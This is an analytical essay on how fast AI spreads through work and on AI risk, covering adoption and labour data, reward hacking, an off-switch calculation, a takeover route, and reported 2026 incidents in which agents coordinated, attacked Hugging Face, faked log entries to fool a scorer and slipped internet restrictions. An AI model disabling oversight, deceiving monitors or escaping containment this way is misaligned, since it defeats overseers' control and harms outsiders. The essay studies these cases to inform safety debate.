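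Both figures now look a little low. The published study puts adoption in late 2024 at 45 percent of adults, and by August 2025 it had reached 54.6 percent, as Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, reported. For use at work, FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, give the following figures from the same survey:

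| | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The survey's current estimate for 2024 is 4.1 percent of work hours, which is above the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted. Their broader point still holds, because 94 percent of work hours in 2026 involved no generative AI. Workers also reported saving slightly less time per hour of use than before, about 21 minutes compared with 23, even though the models had become far more capable. These time savings are self-reported, so they are rough.

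The trend is consistent with both slow and fast change. The share of work hours assisted by AI will take more than thirty years to reach half if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but about eight years if it keeps growing by the same percentage.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which of those they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI. But no task had an adoption rate above 70 percent, so people with nearly identical work differ a lot in whether they use it. "Exposure scores", which predict how much AI could affect each occupation, explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in actual use between occupations, depending on the score.

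Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that some have modest technical skills and that compliance and data privacy rules hold others back. Liability may also limit the use of AI in work that involves care or safety. Narayanan and Kapoor describe obstacles of this kind. But the study also suggests that adoption will deepen, since workers who learn to use AI for one task tend to start using it for others.

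### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project argues that hospital committees and criminal-risk formulas are poor guides to how quickly AI will spread. It considers the sepsis tool typical of the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy a specialised system, connect it to its records and train its staff. Now a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Many of these people never asked their institutions for permission.

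The task survey gives this argument some support. Occupations that used AI more than the exposure scores predicted tended to give workers a lot of autonomy. These workers can change how they do their work without waiting for their employer to reorganise.

However, the figures for doctors and lawyers have the same weakness as the 40 percent figure, because they count users without measuring how much those people use AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for problems also remains responsible for the patient, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. This kind of use can improve decisions without much changing how many doctors a hospital employs.

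The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it transformed shopping. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs, which the government denies. The outlets noted that the odd formula behind the tariffs matched what popular chatbots recommended. If the story were true, one short conversation would have affected most of world trade while adding almost nothing to the hours in the survey.

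In the project's scenario, AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than the average firm. In one survey the project cites, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than the project had expected. The contracts show that a large and cautious institution can move quickly when it worries about rivals, though they don't show how much soldiers rely on AI.

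The two sides are partly measuring different things. Productivity and employment figures cover everyone, including a hospital that waits ten years to adopt AI, so early users cannot change them much by themselves. Political and military power is much more concentrated, and a few early users could change who holds it long before the average office has changed much.

### Software engineers

The number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. If AI replaced workers as soon as it became capable enough, software engineers should have been among the first to lose their jobs, because AI is very good at writing code, few regulations stand in the way, and programmers like new tools.

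They describe software engineering as a sandwich with three layers. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for its faults. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer but has done much less to the other two. Even before AI, studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding.

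The best evidence for the sandwich is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases of finished software. Amdahl's law implies this result if coding had been about 26 percent of the work and the rest did not speed up. In a separate analysis of mobile apps, people did not use the resulting apps any more than before.

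Narayanan and Kapoor also examined several layoffs that the press or the companies had blamed on AI. Snap, which makes Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026 and gave AI as the main reason. But an activist investor had been demanding cuts, and 150 of the jobs were spread across roles in one division, not concentrated in programming. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent said they had made them because of AI they had already put to use.

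New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. By late May 2026, only one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may be under-reporting. More importantly, they think layoffs are the wrong measure of AI's effects, because it is cheaper for firms to hire fewer people and let staff leave over time than to lay people off.

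There is some evidence of slower hiring. Federal Reserve economists estimate that since ChatGPT appeared, employment of software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. That adds up to 8 or 9 percent fewer jobs after three years. The data leave out people who left to start their own businesses, so the real effect may be smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to increase demand for it, and therefore for engineers. In farming, by contrast, demand for workers fell as food got cheaper, because people can eat only so much.

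Mounk suggested to Narayanan that the outer layers of the sandwich may have survived only because AI is not yet good enough, and that companies built around AI from the start may do without most of the people. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay offers two answers to this objection. When AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to make that decision cheaply, so human judgement moves on to harder questions. Society can also use law and custom to keep people accountable for what they deliver, even when machines could do the checking.

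The first answer assumes there will always be harder questions on which people do better than AI, which is what the two sides disagree about. The second is partly a recommendation, which a firm under pressure may ignore to save money on checking. Narayanan and Kapoor regard cases of unsupervised agents deleting company databases as lapses that make the news because they are rare. But they also say nobody has good data on how often people use AI for important work without proper supervision.

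### The American economy in 2026

Labour productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Growth in the latest year was therefore about average for a period of faster growth that began three years before ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, likewise told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the surprising gains so far predate AI.

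The adoption survey gives a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed to productivity growth. The share of work hours that AI saved rose by 0.6 percentage points in a little under two years, or about a third of a point a year. If workers had turned every saved minute into extra output, that would account for about a sixth of the year's productivity growth. The actual contribution could be smaller, because workers may have used some of the time to rest, or larger, because the survey misses automated systems that run without a worker.

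The figures for jobs are more worrying. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

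Narayanan and Kapoor say AI's effects should appear as slower hiring, so the nearly empty layoff filings in New York don't contradict this estimate. But the 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and its past trend, so it includes the effects of anything that moved employment off that trend after 2019. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Those causes fit the timing better, since few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT by April 2023, five months after its release. The drop in entry-level advertisements is better evidence that AI had an effect because it is concentrated in the industries where people use AI most, though those industries may also have over-hired the most.

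Data on particular occupations point the same way. Boesler, in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*, looked at 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified as exposed to AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing along with health care, the fall was 1.6 percent. Customer service lost 130,000 jobs, or 4.8 percent. AI is a plausible cause because chatbots can do part of the job, but the data cannot separate AI from older automation or work moving abroad. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far but that there were signs it was replacing some younger and less experienced ones (reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation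 For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*).

American workers' share of income in businesses outside farming was 53 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy, fell to 49.6 percent. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* traces the decline back to the 1970s and lists many causes besides AI, including globalisation, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of a few hugely profitable firms. Part of the decline comes from how income is measured, because the statistics often count the pay of partners in law firms and hedge funds as profit.

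AI could be lowering labour's share in two ways. As it spreads, it may be taking over some tasks of highly paid workers, who then settle for lower-paid jobs. But the boom in building AI also creates enormous profits for technology companies, which employ relatively few people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff. Profits from selling chips and computing power would reduce labour's share even if customers never found a good use for what they bought, so the decline is weak evidence of how far AI has spread through ordinary work.

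None of these figures looks like the sudden upheaval that some technology executives predicted, and the productivity data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. The most important figure to track is white-collar hiring. If its weakness came mainly from interest rates and the pandemic, it should ease as their effects fade. If AI is the main cause, the weakness should grow as adoption deepens, fastest in the occupations that use AI most.

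### Attackers don't have to wait

The argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy doesn't carry over to deliberate harm. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers could grow quickly. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

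A criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital faces almost none of the delays that slow the hospital's own adoption of AI. The hospital has to test a new system, train its staff, protect patients' data and satisfy regulators, while the criminal can start using a model on the day of its release. The criminal also needs less reliability, because an attack that fails on 99 hospitals and works on the hundredth may still be profitable. The hospital's caution can make things worse if it also delays the use of AI to find weaknesses in its own computers.

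Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a separate argument about misuse. It depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society prepares. A reader can accept all their claims about factories, software engineers and productivity and still reject this argument.

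## Could an AI escape human control and gain physical power?

A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital supplies the motive, but the argument that AI could cause human extinction requires an AI that resists people without being asked to and gains enough physical power to defeat them. Mueller thinks both ideas come from treating machines as if they were alive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect familiar safeguards to keep people in charge, whatever goals an AI has. Events in 2026 tested both positions when AI agents at OpenAI got past their restrictions and broke into another company's systems.

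### Goals without life

Mueller objects first to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that lack them. In his view, a machine has no goals of its own and pursues only what people direct or train it to pursue. According to Georgia Tech, where he teaches, he thinks the boat-racing program circled for points because its reward was badly designed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. Mueller compares it to companies that obey the letter of a regulation while still doing harm. He says computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong.

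The comparison with companies is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company that exploits a loophole often knows what the regulator intended, hides what it is doing and lobbies to keep the loophole open. Regulators may not close it until a bank has failed.

People who worry about extinction don't claim that machines will come alive, either. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea in Bostrom's paper clip story that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paper clips a day for 100 days, and there is a 10 percent chance that its owners will shut it down halfway through. On average it will make

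0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 50,000 = 95,000 clips.

Suppose a machine will make 99,000 clips if it spends one day disabling its off switch, and fewer on average if it leaves the switch working. A program that ranks plans only by the expected number of clips will choose to disable the switch. This choice doesn't depend on a fear of death, and the same calculation applies to a machine that delivers parcels.

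It also assumes that the machine plans ahead, knows about the switch, gives no weight to its owners' wishes and doesn't get caught. If there is a 5 percent chance that the owners will notice the attempt and end the run before the machine makes anything, the average falls to 94,050, and the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. The break-even point is a 4 percent chance of getting caught. Good oversight can therefore restrain even a machine with a bad goal, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope. But if the chance of a shutdown is 50 percent instead of 10, the break-even point rises to 24 percent, so a machine that expects a shutdown has reason to take much bigger risks. A more capable machine is also less likely to get caught.

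### The price of the next paper clip

Mueller also objects on economic grounds that Bostrom's story ignores rising costs. A factory can make its first million clips from cheap wire, but eventually it would have to tear steel out of bridges. If a clip sells for one cent and the next one costs two cents to make, the factory stops production.

A paperclip factory stops production when costs rise too high because its owners care more about money than clips. The machine in Bostrom's story would use money, steel and bridges only to make more clips. Rising costs would slow it down and affect which steel it took first, but would not give it a reason to stop.

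The objection therefore depends on which goal the machine has learned. If every clip counts as much as the first, the machine always gains by making more. If the value of clips grows with the logarithm of their number, one more clip is worth about a millionth as much after a million clips as it was at the start. Almost any drawback to making it then outweighs its value, but only if the machine's goal counts that drawback. Even a machine whose goal is exactly a million clips might use more resources to recheck its count, unless its goal also favors leaving those resources alone.

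Mueller is right that nobody has much reason to build such a single-minded machine. Customers pay for computing time, so developers want AI that finishes a job within a budget. But a model can learn to be careful with its own budget without learning to care about harm to anyone else, and developers can't just look up how much weight it gives to that harm.

### Power without a body

Mueller also accuses believers in AI takeover of imagining that AI would be omnipotent. He argues that an AI would need energy, money, supply chains and machines to act for it before it could threaten humanity, and that a data centre alone controls none of these. He adds that physics limits how much any machine can compute, although those limits are too remote to settle whether an AI could take over.

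A head of government doesn't need a strong body to command an army, because other people do the physical work. An AI could likewise get people to act for it by paying them, deceiving them, or sending instructions through computer systems they already trust. It might not need robots until late in the process, if at all. But soldiers obey a head of government because they accept the authority of the office, and an AI would need some way to get that kind of obedience.

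Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents, describes a possible route in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). A group of agents could first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers, weaken the systems that would detect it, and recruit newer, more capable models as the company built them. The company, unaware of this, would keep paying for the chips and electricity. As it handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and of future models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the group might be able to seize military power. People could also lose their influence gradually, without any takeover.

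This answers Mueller's point about supply chains, because people keep them running. People could also stop the process at any step, since each one depends on a company failing to find the hidden operation, and the last also depends on governments trusting systems they cannot check. Cotra thought in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, but did not predict a takeover in that time.

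The agents that Cotra investigated did not come close to supporting themselves. Early on July 12, many of them, including the main coordinators of their attack, stopped running at the same time, probably because some outside process ended their runs. When the company they had attacked cut off their access, some agents noted that they would wait. They still depended completely on other people's computers, as Mueller would expect.

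### Safeguards without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone has to completely solve alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend, before people can use advanced AI safely. The AI Futures Project quotes their argument that there are many kinds of control between locking an AI in a box and having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, which test how well a system meets its stated goals before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring, which lets people step in when a system departs from its expected behaviour. They also favour fail-safes, like the circuit breakers on stock markets, and the principle of least privilege, a standard rule of computer security that gives a program access only to what its job requires.

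They credit alignment training with making language models less harmful and easier to sell. But they would not rely on a model to judge whether a request is dangerous. Judging well would require a great deal of personal data about the user, and giving the model that data would create a new security risk.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is important while AI is close to the human level. In the hopeful ending of its scenario, a mediocre control system helps keep humanity alive long enough to find something better. But the project doubts that such methods can control a much more capable AI. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. Mickens says a good password will probably stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. The project would prefer not to have such an enemy,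 which for AI means getting its goals right. It also points out that the CIA still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, however secure its computers are.

But the CIA doesn't rely on loyalty alone. Because vetting sometimes fails, intelligence agencies show employees only the secrets they need for their jobs, which limits the damage one traitor can do. This is the same principle as least privilege. Restricting access sometimes fails too, as it did when Aldrich Ames spied for Moscow from inside the CIA for nine years.

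Combining safeguards helps, but less than simple arithmetic suggests. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one act in a thousand gets past all three. A company that ran 20,000 agents, each of which tried one dangerous act, would still miss about 20. The failures may also be related, since an AI that can fool one automated monitor can probably fool a second built from the same model.

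### What happened in July

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* (2026), they compromised 41 of its servers.

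Mueller had argued that scheming and reward hacking had not appeared in systems that customers use. Scheming is deliberate deception by an AI in pursuit of its own aims. The claim about reward hacking was already doubtful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, a fault the company traced partly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which supports Mueller's view that people notice such problems and fix them.

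The July attack does not contradict the literal wording of his claim, because the agents were taking part in a test and about 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, although OpenAI had switched off the model's filters against hacking for the test. But the distinction between tested and deployed systems is reassuring only if faults in a test don't affect outsiders, and this attack affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

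The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation for two months before anyone realised. They were nearly discovered in early July, when heavy agent activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused several tests, closed one weakness and erased the agents' messages. It restarted on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

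Anthropic and Meta also reported smaller incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Why the agents did it

The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI gave the agents a bad test. Its own investigation found that 198 of the 898 tasks were practically impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these. In earlier training, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software had similarly got hold of the hidden original and copied it, and the training system rewarded the correct result. This fits Mueller's account of reward hacking.

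But the boat program had no information that its designers wanted it to win a race. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about which methods counted, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical. They still joined it, so better instructions alone would not have prevented their participation.

The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI model sorted the reasons that the agents had given in their chains of thought, the text they generate while working through a problem:

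| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring system | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records from private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack in the test | 25 |
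| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents were trying to do well on the test. They thought a scoring system would check the record of their work and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to deceive it and attacked a real company to help them do so. OpenAI had no such check. The agents already had a way to work out the answers and could have gotten a perfect score by submitting them.

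The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials are the best evidence for instrumental convergence. OpenAI had not asked for either, and many agents had no clear plan for using them, but more access is useful for almost any task. One reader of Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description and suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information had become a useful way to do so. That is a fair description of the July attack, and it is also what instrumental convergence predicts.

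Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Nobody had told them to do this at the start of the test, but OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain it. Other agents were more careful about their own results. One estimated that another attempt to tamper with the scoring had less than a 5 percent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of ruining its result, so it decided not to try. Mueller is right that a machine can weigh the possible harms of an action, but this agent considered only the harm to its own score.

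The agents did deceive on a small scale. According to Mint, OpenAI concluded that their attempts had not affected the final logs that human reviewers saw. But Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed. Most of these looked like obvious tests, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people. That falls short of a plan to escape human control, though the same methods could mislead a human investigator.

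This evidence about motives is weaker than it looks in the table. The investigators did not have time to check the AI's sorting carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also cites research showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reveal its real goals. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse.

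Another explanation is that the people in charge were at fault. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* describes the attack as "a chain of poor human decisions". Hendrix (2026), in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, reports that many observers thought OpenAI was blaming a "rogue" AI for choices that its executives and engineers had made. OpenAI ran capable hacking agents without their usual filters, gave them impossible tasks and failed to keep them off the internet. Its monitoring at the time did not cover every run in which models used tools. Because OpenAI did not have good safeguards fully in place, the July attack is weak evidence of how well such safeguards work.

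However, weak containment only explains how the agents got out. They must also have been looking for a way around it, because an ordinary program in the same badly secured environment would have stayed where it was.

### The September pause

OpenAI made large changes after July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announces stronger isolation for risky work and monitoring of all training and tests in which the company's more capable models use tools. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches. Staff are expected to stop the activity if the monitoring raises an alarm and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run.

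These changes were not enough, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). On September 20 an agent in training was searching for a person who had written a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the restrictions and began sending questions to a public chatbot. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that after a successful test question, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues about the person, and the other four asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

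The harm was trivial compared with July's, but this incident is a better test of OpenAI's safeguards because the company had just strengthened them. The monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. That is five times the 30 minutes in the August rules.

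OpenAI said that its reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", so a badly chosen reward does not explain it this time. That doesn't prove the agent had an independent goal, because almost everything it did served the search it had been given, and a model still in training may not yet have learned to avoid what the training penalises. But it weakens Mueller's suggestion that computer scientists can fix such faults by reprogramming, because OpenAI had already specified the right behaviour and still did not get it. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

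OpenAI also paused the rest of the training and testing of its most capable models, along with most uses of them that involved tools. It resumed training on October 1. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as record-keeping, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now trains its leading models without live internet access. It also wants developers to produce a structured argument that training is safe before they continue it, though OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

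These are mostly the kinds of safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and no similar escape has come to light since the company tightened them. In October, however, METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits whose researchers had investigated the July attack, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

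The AI Futures Project can point out that the agents were not superintelligent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, did badly in Epoch AI's research test. If models at that level can find security gaps that a leading AI company has missed, more capable ones will probably find more. Defenders can use the same ability to find the gaps first, as OpenAI did in September. They also control the computers, but they have to close every important gap because an agent needs only one.

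OpenAI uses both control and alignment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that it should not rely on isolation alone. The company depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach suits the first stage better than the second, because a useful agent needs access to email, code or money, and it could misuse any permission it gets.

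OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. People could then oversee systems that work too fast for them to follow. But if the guarding models had bad goals, the safeguards would fail, so control would depend on getting at least some models' goals right.

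## Are estimates of extinction risk good enough to guide policy?

No experiment can settle the arguments about capability, goals and control before highly advanced AI exists, so many people express their overall judgement as a probability of extinction. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger put it at more than 10 percent within a decade. This was his own estimate, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he is worried about superintelligence, which he said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align.

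Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "not an unreasonable estimate" of extinction risk and that it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. But NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said nobody really knows how to estimate it. He called his own range of 10 to 20 percent a gut feeling in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

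Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 at zero. In October he said of Hinton's warning, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026)). He is right, but his own estimate of zero has no better basis, and his company sells chips to AI companies. Huang's figure and Hubinger's don't strictly conflict, because Hubinger's covers the decade to 2036.

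In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify an estimate of extinction risk well enough for a government to base restrictions on it. They don't object to academics or companies forecasting extinction, but they think a government has to explain why it restricts what people may do.

### Where a probability could come from

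Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

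Some critics use human history to argue that the risk of extinction is very low. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so these critics think an estimate for the next century should start close to zero. This is a good argument about volcanoes and asteroids, which were a danger throughout that time, but none of those centuries contained advanced AI. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, makes a similar point about deaths that AI has already caused. A trend line through them would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

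A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The argument for extinction risk has four premises, and the resulting estimate depends entirely on guesses about how likely each one is. If each has a 10 percent chance, the total is 0.01 percent. At 50 percent each it is about 6 percent, and at 80 percent each it is 41 percent.

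### Why a good record doesn't help much

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement. A good track record might lead people to trust a number that a forecaster can't explain, but skill at predicting one kind of event isn't evidence of skill at predicting a very different kind. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year, which few people would believe.

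A forecaster's track record is also a poor test of whether they exaggerate very small risks. If a forecaster says 1 percent when the true chance is one in a million, the expected Brier score on that question gets worse by only about 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that confidently telling the two apart would take about a trillion forecasts using Brier scores, or about 100 million using a logarithmic score.

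They conclude that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable", which goes too far. Someone could detect it by checking a forecaster's 1 percent forecasts separately from the rest. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1 percent chance of happening, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of them did. A few hundred questions could therefore expose a forecaster who kept giving a 1 percent chance to one-in-a-million events. But those questions would have to be about events like coups and bank failures, and a forecaster who is accurate about those may not be accurate about AI.

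Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules could also push estimates up. A forecaster who gives equal weight to a risk of 10 percent and a risk of one in a million should report the average, about 5 percent, even though that matches neither belief. However, the average is the right number for weighing costs against benefits, and is misleading only if the 10 percent didn't deserve half the weight.

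### What forecasters and researchers have said

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most elaborate attempt to collect such estimates in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the wording of the extinction question. It asked for the chance that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each of three dates. The medians were:

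| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about 8 times for 2100. The experts also disagreed among themselves, since a quarter of them put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less and another quarter at 12 percent or more. Few participants changed their minds over months of discussion.

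Doubts about AGI don't fully explain the superforecasters' low figures. In a survey after the tournament, they were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, still far below Hubinger's figure for a single decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if policymakers trusted either group, it should be the superforecasters. Later evidence weakens that advice. By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6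 percent.

The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that forecasters' past accuracy doesn't show whose extinction estimates to believe.

The results partly support starting from base rates. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But that rule would have done badly on the AI questions, where scores rose faster than forecasters expected.

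Surveys reach more people than the tournament did, but they require less work from each person. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, they asked how likely it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of it. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. "Disempowerment" could include a future in which everyone survives but AI makes all the important decisions, so the 5 percent isn't comparable with the tournament's figures.

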